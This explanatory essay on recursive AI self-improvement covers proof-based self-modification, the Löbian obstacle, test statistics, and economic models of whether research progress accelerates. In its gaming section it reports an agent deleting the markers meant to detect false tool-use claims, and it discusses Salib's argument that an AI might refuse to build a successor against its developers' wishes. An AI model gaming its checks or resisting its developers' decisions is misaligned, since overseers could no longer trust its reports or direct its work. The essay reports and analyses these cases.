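Every self-improvement loop needs a standard for which changes to keep. If the standard is too loose, harmful changes pile up, and if it is too strict, the system never changes. A system can try to prove that a change helps, test the changed version, or rely on somebody's judgement. Proof gives the most certainty but works for the fewest changes.

### Proof before every change

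Schmidhuber (2003) designed the strictest loop of this kind in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, what its designers know about the environment, and a formula for success that accounts for computing time. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that making it now leads to more expected success than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of its code, including the searcher.

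If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof in favor of a change therefore shows that making the change now is better than waiting for another, so the machine can't get stuck with a small gain that blocks a larger one.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, but adds that humans couldn't do much in such cases either. That is a weak defence, because developers improve AI all the time without proofs. For example, nobody proved in advance that models would do better if they reasoned at length before answering.

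For a learned network, such a proof is far out of reach. To prove that new weights will write better software, a machine would need axioms about the software people will ask for, an exact formula for "better", and a way to follow the combined effect of billions of weights that nobody can interpret. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program has a property such as intelligence. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, engineers can prove that a simplified circuit gives the same output as the original for every input. Proof therefore suits changes that make a calculation more efficient without changing its result.

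### Why a system can't vouch for its successor

Even a system that could prove things about behaviour would run into the Löbian obstacle, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 and named after the logician Martin Löb. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains how it arises.

Suppose a system acts only after proving that the action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. It is deciding whether to switch on a smarter successor that also requires a proof in T before each action. The system can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor would hardly be smarter if the system could predict them all. But it can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will never act without first proving in T that the action is safe.

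The system can prove that T will have proved each action safe, but it needs to prove that each action will be safe. To get from one to the other, it needs the principle that whatever T proves is true, and it must prove that principle in T because it accepts only proofs in T. Löb's theorem rules this out. The theorem says that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can also prove S. If T could prove the principle for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 = 1 and that any action is safe.

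So the system has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Fallenstein and Soares show that a Gödel machine has the same problem with any rewrite that keeps its axioms.

Programming the system to trust its successor's proofs anyway leads to a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose a system's goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will eventually press it, so waiting still achieves the goal. It reasons the same way at every later moment, so it never presses the button. The obstacle prevents this failure, because a system that can't trust its later self presses the button immediately.

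### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is a stack of theories. T0 is ordinary mathematics, T1 adds the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on. A system that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6, but after seven rewrites it reaches T0 and can't approve another successor this way. Fallenstein also found an endless series in which each theory can show that what the next one proves is true, so the number of rewrites has no limit. This works only for statements that a computer could check moment by moment, such as that the AI has not destroyed the world by a given time.

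Other proposals change what the successor may do or how it reasons. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver notes that the problem becomes much easier if the successor may only think, as a theorem-proving assistant, while the original takes all the actions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's theorem.

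A system could also settle for probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. The best-developed method of this kind is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It gives every mathematical statement a probability and keeps revising those probabilities, like prices in a betting market, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner learns to trust its own later opinions. Assuming it will later consider a statement more than 90% likely, it already considers the statement at least about 90% likely. But this trust covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm, not the actions of a redesigned successor, and the algorithm is far too slow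 to use.

Using probabilities doesn't remove every difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, falls into the procrastination paradox. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that certain agents which maximise expected success would have no reason to rewrite themselves. One of these proofs relies on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's decisions never work against each other.

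The obstacle rules out a kind of certainty that AI developers already lack. Mathematicians can't prove from their usual axioms that those axioms are consistent, but engineers rely on mathematics anyway. The obstacle would matter most to someone who wanted a guarantee that a safety property will survive any number of rewrites.

### Whether a system must understand itself

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues suggest a different barrier, an introspection threshold. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that below some critical level of complexity, a machine that builds machines can only build simpler ones, while above it the machine can build others as complex as itself or more so. By analogy, they propose that AI can keep improving itself only if it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever it is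 improving. This isn't paradoxical, because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can obtain its own code and simulate itself running. Zhang and colleagues judge that today's language models have only "quasi-introspection".

Yampolskiy is more pessimistic, and suspects that a system's complexity may grow faster than its ability to understand itself. A squirrel, for example, can't understand a squirrel's brain. He also argues that a system's complete model of itself would fill its whole memory. Zhang and colleagues avoid the memory problem by allowing the system's description of itself to be shorter than a full copy of its weights.

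The threshold is a hypothesis, and the argument for it is weaker when a system can experiment. Human brains evolved without anyone understanding how they work, and a developer can keep an altered copy of a system because it scores higher, without knowing why. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, which makes testing more important.

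### What gets past a test

Suppose a system proposes 100 changes to itself, of which 5 are real improvements, and its test accepts 90% of the improvements and 10% of the rest. On average, it keeps 4.5 improvements and 9.5 other changes, so only about a third of the 14 changes it keeps are improvements. These proportions are plausible, since an AI that rewrote a research agent in work by Srikanth and colleagues kept 7 of 99 rewrites.

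The system can retest the survivors on fresh questions, raise the pass mark, or use a longer test. The last two rows of the table assume that test scores follow a bell curve.

| Method | Good changes kept | Others kept | Share that are good | Testing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% | 100 tests |
| Retest the survivors once | 4.05 | 0.95 | 81% | 114 |
| Retest them twice | 3.6 | 0.1 | 97% | 119 |
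| One test with a higher pass mark | 3.0 | 0.95 | 76% | 100 |
| Higher pass mark, twice as many questions | 4.5 | 0.95 | 83% | Equal to 200 |

Retesting is worthwhile because it removes nine tenths of the false improvements for 14% more testing. It also loses some good changes, and when a loop is running out of ideas, it may be better not to lose any. The test also becomes less useful as good ideas get rarer. If only 1 change in 100 were an improvement, a single test would keep, on average, 0.9 good changes and 9.9 others out of every 100.

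A loop can still make progress with a poor test. With the single test, the system improves overall as long as the average false improvement does less than about half as much harm as the average real one does good. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* similarly proves that small models benefit from checking their own answers if the checking errors stay within certain bounds. Yampolskiy worries that the harm builds up, because bugs that don't affect performance are hard to detect and can accumulate over generations until the system starts making mistakes when it evaluates the next change.

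All this assumes that a bad change passes by luck and will probably fail the next time. If half of the 9.5 false improvements pass because the test is flawed, about 4.75 will pass every repeat and outnumber the good changes, however often the system runs the test.

### Gaming the score

AI systems are good at finding such flaws. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes systems that learned to play video games and lost points for being killed. They discovered complicated sequences of moves that crashed the game just before they would have lost. Something similar happened inside a self-improvement loop with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that rewrote its own code. Its agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they hadn't, so its developers had the system try to fix this. One version deleted the markers used to detect the false claims, and scored well without solving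 the problem.

A self-improvement loop tries many changes and keeps the ones that score highest, which makes gaming the test more likely even if no agent sets out to cheat. It also favors changes that score well by luck. If 100 useless changes each get a score that varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them will appear to gain about 2.5 points.

Liu and colleagues describe several rules meant to make decisions about accepting a changed system more reliable. One compares the old and new versions on the same tasks and checks for lost abilities. Another limits how often changes are wrongly accepted when the system chooses each new change based on earlier results. But good statistics don't help much if the system can rewrite the test. Liu and colleagues point to work showing that a loop that also changes its own evaluators needs an independent standard to check them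 against.

### Training on its own output

Errors can also enter through the training data. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when each generation of a model learns from text that the previous one wrote. Suppose one document in a thousand covers some rare subject, and a model writes a thousand documents for its successor, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of covering it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, in which case the successor never learns about the subject and can't pass it on. Common material survives, so an average test score may hardly change at first.

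Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Dohmatob and others that even a tiny share of AI-written text in the training data can trigger collapse, after which a larger training set no longer helps. The risk to self-improvement depends on how the loop is set up. Rare material can't vanish if the developer keeps the original data in every round. A reliable check also adds information that the model didn't have. For example, a computer can run the model's programs and discard the ones that fail, so that the next generation trains only on those that passed. Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude's behaviour with text that AI had largely written, so such data isn't harmful in itself. The danger is greatest where nothing outside the model can tell good output from bad.

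### Judging what no test can score

Much of AI research is hard to evaluate quickly. A new architecture may do worse than the old one in a small model and better in a large one. A theory of why training works may take years to prove useful, and researchers may never learn whether they were right to abandon a line of research.

Yampolskiy argues that no change to a general intelligence is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area usually comes with a loss in another. If one version plays better chess and the other better poker, somebody has to decide which matters more. He also says nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. That goes a bit too far, since a weak chess player can see who won a game between two masters. But the weak player can't tell which of two quiet moves was better, and research involves many decisions like that.

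Even an accurate score can measure the wrong thing. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between agents' scores on coding tests and their potential for further self-improvement. Observing that potential directly requires letting an agent produce several generations of descendants and evaluating them, which takes far longer than a coding test.

Developers can ask another AI to judge, which is quick and cheap. But if the judge is a copy of the model that did the work, a mistake that looked right to one will probably look right to the other. Asking ten copies then resembles repeating a flawed test ten times. Human experts make different mistakes, but they are slow, and they will find it harder to judge the work as it moves beyond their own ability. Wherever a loop depends on judgement, each round either takes longer or lets more errors through. (Trials of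 AI on open-ended research give some idea of how much this matters in practice.)

### Whether an AI would want a successor

An AI that can't check its successor might prefer not to build one. Salib argues that an improved AI threatens the original for the same reasons that a very capable AI threatens humans. The improved AI may have different goals and may be able to get its way.

Copying the training goal wouldn't solve this. In Salib's example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and because it learns to make them by bending metal, it comes to value bending. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but from the first AI's point of view it wastes metal. Exact copies might not be safe either, because an AI that wants to bend as much metal as possible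 *itself* would compete with its copies. Li and colleagues provide some support for the general point, because their two models could end up with different values despite identical final training.

Salib considers the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and giving a successor its own goals. In three of the six possible orders, the AI recognises the risk before it can pass on its goals, which leads to a pause, while in the other three it improves itself without stopping. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest of the three abilities and passing on goals the hardest. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

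*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, takes the opposite and usual view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. This doesn't answer Salib, who agrees that greater ability is useful but asks who will end up using it. Still, Salib's AI seems too cautious. Suppose a successor would achieve ten times as much as the original if it shared the original's goals, and nothing the original wants if it didn't. Building it is then worth the gamble if the chance of shared goals is above 10%. The AI would need better odds if a hostile successor could do active harm, and could accept worse odds if its developers were about to replace it anyway.

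An AI can also alter itself without training a replacement. Better tools, a better scaffold, a larger store of notes and faster chips leave its weights unchanged, so they are much less likely to change its goals. Salib concedes that faster hardware carries relatively little risk, though a mind running at a very different speed might come to want different things. Changing its own weights is more dangerous, and Salib argues that it makes no difference whether the AI builds the new version or becomes it, since the goals may shift either way. But it does matter whether the original stays in charge, because the original could then test a changed copy in isolation and delete it if its goals had shifted, though such a test could still miss a copy that hid its goals.

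AI companies now decide whether to train a successor. The agents in the Athanor experiment improved another model because the researchers told them to. Salib's argument would start to matter if an AI had lasting goals of its own and enough control over the research to refuse.

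## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

In most of the self-improvement loops that researchers have run, later gains were harder to get than earlier ones. In the Athanor experiment, each extra point cost about forty times as much near the end as at the start. This doesn't show that AI progress as a whole will slow down, because the agents in that experiment never became better researchers. If they had, progress might have stayed steady or even sped up despite the rising difficulty. Economists compare the effects of rising difficulty and better researchers using an equation they first applied to human research.

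### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. With a constant c added, it is

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, so it doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. At 0.6 they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them make the same discoveries. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of constant size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. At 0.5, that percentage drops by 29% each time efficiency doubles.

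As long as people do the research, L grows only when somebody hires more of them. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If a doubling of efficiency also halves the cost of running a model, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth speeds up by itself if the exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. This is equivalent to the return to research, r = λ/β, being above 1.

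For the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last, the research workforce has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. At r = 1.2, the workforce has to grow only 1.78-fold, so the next doubling comes sooner. At r = 0.8, it has to grow 2.38-fold, so the next doubling takes longer.

In Bostrom's terms, L is optimization power, and the work needed for each doubling is recalcitrance. Recalcitrance rises at r = 1.2 as well as at r = 0.8, but at r = 1.2 the workforce grows faster than the work. A sceptic therefore has to show more than that ideas are getting harder to find. The difficulty has to rise faster than AI's capacity for research. (If recalcitrance meant the work per unit of efficiency instead of per doubling, it would fall whenever β is below 1, since each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before.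 This is the same problem of scale as with chess ratings.)

The analysis above includes labour as the only input to research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add the condition that extra labour can substitute for the computing power used in experiments.

### How fast progress would speed up or slow down

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and λ is 0.6. The table shows what happens at three values of β.

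| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | The same | 1.11 times |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 45 months | 60 months | 100 months |
| Twenty doublings in total | 67 months | 120 months | 383 months |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. They take just under four years at r = 1.2 and five years at r = 1, so an r slightly above 1 doesn't produce a sudden jump. After two years, efficiency would have doubled 4.5 times at r = 1.2, 4 times at r = 1 and 3.5 times at r = 0.8. These paths might be hard to tell apart with noisy data, even though they are very different by the twentieth doubling.

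If r were much higher, at 3 (β = 0.2), ten doublings would take 23 months, and the formula would reach infinity less than two months later. The formula must fail before then. Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time for each round of self-improvement rapidly shrinks towards zero. Any given set of chips also has a best possible program, so r must fall as AI approaches it.

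The distance to that limit may matter more than whether r is 0.9 or 1.2. If AI could become only ten times as efficient, it would get there in 18 months with an r of 1.2 and in 20 months at a steady pace. If it could become ten thousand times as efficient, it would take 54 months with the same r and 80 months at a steady pace. The human brain suggests that there is a lot of room for improvement, at least in learning from less data, but nobody has measured how much.

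The value of r also doesn't determine the pace by itself. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, r is still 1.2, but ten doublings take 52 months instead of 45, because λ exceeds β by only half as much.

### What past research suggests

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage, the growth in research effort must cancel the growing difficulty of finding ideas. So r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

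The best-known evidence from other industries is a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. This shows only that β is above 0, though people often cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Suppose an industry's products double in quality every two years while its research effort doubles every ten. Ideas are getting harder to find, yet r is 5. Most industries have no explosion because their improved products, such as a better variety of wheat, can't work as researchers.

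Software is a closer comparison. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r in five fields.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, by how little practice a system needs | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 1.28 to 6.90 |
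| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best data, and its central estimate is below 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarizes the software results as a return, r, of about 1.25. That is a fair middle value, but an r of 0.8 is also quite plausible on this evidence.

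Erdil and colleagues caution that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably overestimates the return for chess substantially. Even for chess, the evidence that more effort causes more progress is weak. They couldn't rule out that the link exists partly because people work harder on a program that is already improving quickly.

The same problems affect estimates for AI itself. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability was above 1, but the range also included values below 1, and the data on effort and progress were poor. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) were more confident, concluding that AI software had probably been improving faster than research effort had grown, which would put r above 1. An r above 1 is compatible with ideas getting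 harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson among those who find that software progress doesn't accelerate on its own unless AI adds to the research effort.

Much of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is growing. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. These figures give an r of 0.4 and 2.1 if research effort triples each year, or 0.6 and 3.3 if it doubles. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, so either assumption is reasonable. The published data therefore don't show whether the loop would slow down or accelerate.

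### Measuring the whole loop

The simple version of the equation also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research labour. But developers often use a gain in efficiency to make a more capable model instead of running more copies of the old one, and nobody can work out from first principles how much more research the better model will do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three links. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to the research effort. The strength of each link is the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the cause. If the three strengths multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates even when the number of people and the amount of computing power stay the same.

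The parameter r measures how strongly research effort affects efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, in which case r would be 1.

To link efficiency to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score on many tests. Doubling the computing power used to train a model has tended to raise its score by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling efficiency does the same, since both let a developer do more with a given set of chips.

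The strength of the last link, from capability to research effort, is almost unknown, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong it must be for each doubling of efficiency to produce another. They find that one extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency roughly double the research effort, which is just enough to produce another doubling when r is 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

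They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. On these numbers, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

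A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. At 9% a point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, which leads to a smaller gain in efficiency, and so on. Together, these gains eventually give an outside push, such as hiring more researchers, about 2.3 times the effect it would have had without feedback. But progress would slow down if the outside pushes stopped growing.

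The 9% average is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the staff overestimated their gains. Making engineers four times as fast also doesn't make research four times as productive, because research needs more than labour. If the true gain were twofold, the average would be 4.4% a point.

An average over 16 points also hides any trend. If the first eight points had made no difference to research and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the average would still be 9%, but the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold. That assumption is extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

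The threshold depends on r. If r were 2, each point would need to add only about 8%, and the loop would already be strong enough. If r were 0.825, as in computer chess, each point would need to add about 19%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while efficiency still triples each year, r is below 1. But the estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024, and efficiency may now be growing faster too.

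The comparison of 9% with 15% is weak evidence because so many of the figures behind it are loose. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data would help more than a better model. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents. The ideal experiment would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

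The calibration also leaves out the revenue loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the models further. Cunningham and colleagues exclude it because it is slower than the research loop. In their theory, the strengths of the two loops add, so together they could pass the threshold even if the research loop alone did not.

### Acceleration in a few skills

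An AI system can be excellent at improving algorithms without being good at much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Recursive self-improvement requires only the narrow capabilities to improve. If coding and optimization problems have answers that a computer can check, while negotiation or medicine needs data that no company has, then efficiency gains could accelerate while broad capabilities improve at an ordinary pace.

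Whether this happens depends on how much each further gain in efficiency adds to broad capability. So far, the Epoch index has risen by nearly the same amount each time computing power has grown by a given factor, which suggests that these gains aren't adding less than before. But many of the tests in the index have answers that are easy to check, so it may be a poor guide to the skills that would lag behind.

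AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of computation, each accounting for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that half ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total by 49.5%. No improvement to that half can cut the total by more than 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other part. Gains end even sooner in a part that is already close to its limit. For example, a kernel that uses a chip at 50% of its potential can become at most twice as fast.

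METR found some direct evidence of agents running out of ideas when it had them speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. For the human competitors, each 1% gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first gains cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This fits what Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty call the apple-picking model, in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and then get almost nothing from further searching. However, the agents' results come from a single run that used the same AI model throughout, so they show how soon one agent gets stuck, and a better agent might find improvements that this one couldn't.

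A spurt in narrow skills could also lead to broader improvement. If agents working only to raise a test score discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while in use, the lack of data in other fields would matter much less. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility, but its probability is hard to estimate because it depends on a discovery that nobody has made.

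### Arguments about where the trend is heading

The measurements don't settle the matter, so people also argue from history and from their experience of research. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that using intelligence to make more intelligence brings high returns, and cited human evolution as evidence. Modern human brains are only a few times larger than those of the ancestors we share with chimpanzees, and are built on much the same plan. Natural selection didn't need vastly more time or pressure for each step between them, and the last steps led to science and spacecraft. If ways to improve minds ran out quickly, human intelligence should have been much harder to evolve.

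This is good evidence that small changes to a mind can have very large effects, but it is weaker evidence about r. Natural selection didn't get better at improving brains as brains improved, so the example lacks the loop that Yudkowsky wants to predict. The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. Humans achieve far more than chimpanzees, but much of that comes from knowledge built up over thousands of generations by people whose brains hardly changed. The gap would look much smaller if it were measured by what one human could do without a culture to learn from.

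Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen took the opposite view and described a "complexity brake," in which further progress becomes harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes a summary of the argument in *Lossy self-improvement*. According to the summary, patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since.

Patents are a poor measure of ideas, since they depend on the law and on what companies choose to protect. Even if they were a good measure, the decline would show only that each person produces fewer inventions as easy ones run out, which is what a positive β means. Inventors in 1900 also couldn't double their own number by inventing something, as AI systems might. Allen's argument also assumes that progress depends on understanding intelligence, but developers have made neural networks far more capable while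 understanding very little about how they work inside. That lack of understanding may eventually slow progress, but so far it hasn't done so by much.

Lambert's own case is stronger because it comes from building models. AI is already central to the work, but Lambert expects friction to make the trend "more linear than exponential". One source of friction is that agents are good at raising a single score, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. In Lambert's experience, over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other skills. Another is that copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Lambert also mentions company politics over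 who gets computing power, but thinks it has little effect on the pace.

In the research equation, agents that duplicate each other's work lower λ. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.5, r would be 0.6 and progress would slow down even with AI doing all the research, so Lambert could well be right. However, some of this friction looks fixable. Groups of Gemini agents wasted less effort when each agent's instructions contained a different number. The agents in the Athanor experiment chose their own tasks for four days, so the supply of human ideas didn't limit them, though they all settled on the same data source within an hour. "Linear" is also ambiguous, because the Epoch index can rise in a straight line while efficiency grows exponentially.

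Lambert's hardest point to answer is that agents may be very good at refining known methods and still not discover a new kind of AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks mathematics shows otherwise. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes Patel's comparison of a 2023 model that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers with a 2026 model that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because both have many overlooked results that a persistent researcher could find by combining ideas from different fields, and because a computer can check the answers.

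The comparison undermines the claim that AI can only refine what people have already found. But a proof is either valid or not, and checking it takes little computing power, whereas many ideas in AI research are slow and expensive to test. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel grants that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. If developing those abilities requires the kind of discovery Lambert has in mind, either AI would have to make at least one such discovery without them, or people would have to make it.

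Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. As Smith summarises the argument, AI can still automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Smith also cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

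Each improvement should be expected to take more research effort than the last, and this doesn't show that the loop is too weak. At r = 1.2, the workforce needed to keep up the pace grows by 78% with each doubling of efficiency, and progress still accelerates. Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak is more relevant. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a much stronger loop. Their figure of a 9% gain in research productivity per index point would make it less than twice too weak. In their model, with r at 1, Naam's estimate would mean that 16 points on the index have raised research productivity by only about 30 to 60% in total, instead of fourfold. That isn't far-fetched, given how unreliable the fourfold figure is.

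Naam also argued that there was no sign of acceleration yet. That claim now looks weaker than the rest of the case, because a METR report from November 2026, quoted by Smith, found that progress at Anthropic had sped up in late 2025. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Smith points out that the report relies on data that aren't public, and an acceleration that began while companies were also adding people and chips needn't be self-sustaining. Naam expects very rapid progress in any case and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Naam's estimate differs from the one by Cunningham and colleagues mainly because they disagree about how much more productive AI has made AI research.

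## Computing power and waiting time as limits on improvement

The simple form of the research equation has only one input, labour. But a company with a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas and time for the tests to finish. More or better thinking may not remove these limits, and either could hold progress back even if the return to research (r) were well above 1.

### When labour can replace computing power

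AI companies use part of their computing power to run the experiments researchers need to test ideas. If AI made research labour plentiful, the effect on progress would depend on how far labour can replace this computing power.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, like gas and electric heating. They call them complements if each is of little use without the other, like bicycle frames and wheels. Labour and compute would be substitutes if a larger research staff could get the same results from fewer or smaller experiments by planning them better. They would be complements if every promising idea could be tested only with a large training run.

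The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company's ratio of compute to labour rises by σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With equal weight on both inputs, the standard formula is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Research effort (F), experimental compute (K) and labour (L) all start at 1. AI then raises labour a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises to (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30. If σ is ½, it rises to only 1/(½ + ½ × 0.01), or about 1.98.

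| | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 30 | 2,550 |
| Borderline (σ = 1) | 10 | 100 |
| Complements (σ = ½) | 1.98 | Just under 2 |

In the last row, no amount of labour can double research effort. Progress with a fixed stock of chips could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because it would mean human researchers could produce an intelligence explosion without AI. If labour and computing power are complements, progress would continue, but its pace would depend on the growth of computing power, which has been about 3.3-fold a year.

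### Estimates from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how the ratio of research compute to staff changed at four companies as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their 27 yearly observations ran to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek.

They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then counted experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so that a given amount of compute allows fewer experiments as models grow, and the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without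 extra experiments.

The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If each operation becomes ten times cheaper but the largest training run uses a thousand times as many operations, that run costs a hundred times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they were replacing labour with it if the relevant price is that of an operation, or that they couldn't manage without it if the relevant price is that of a large experiment.

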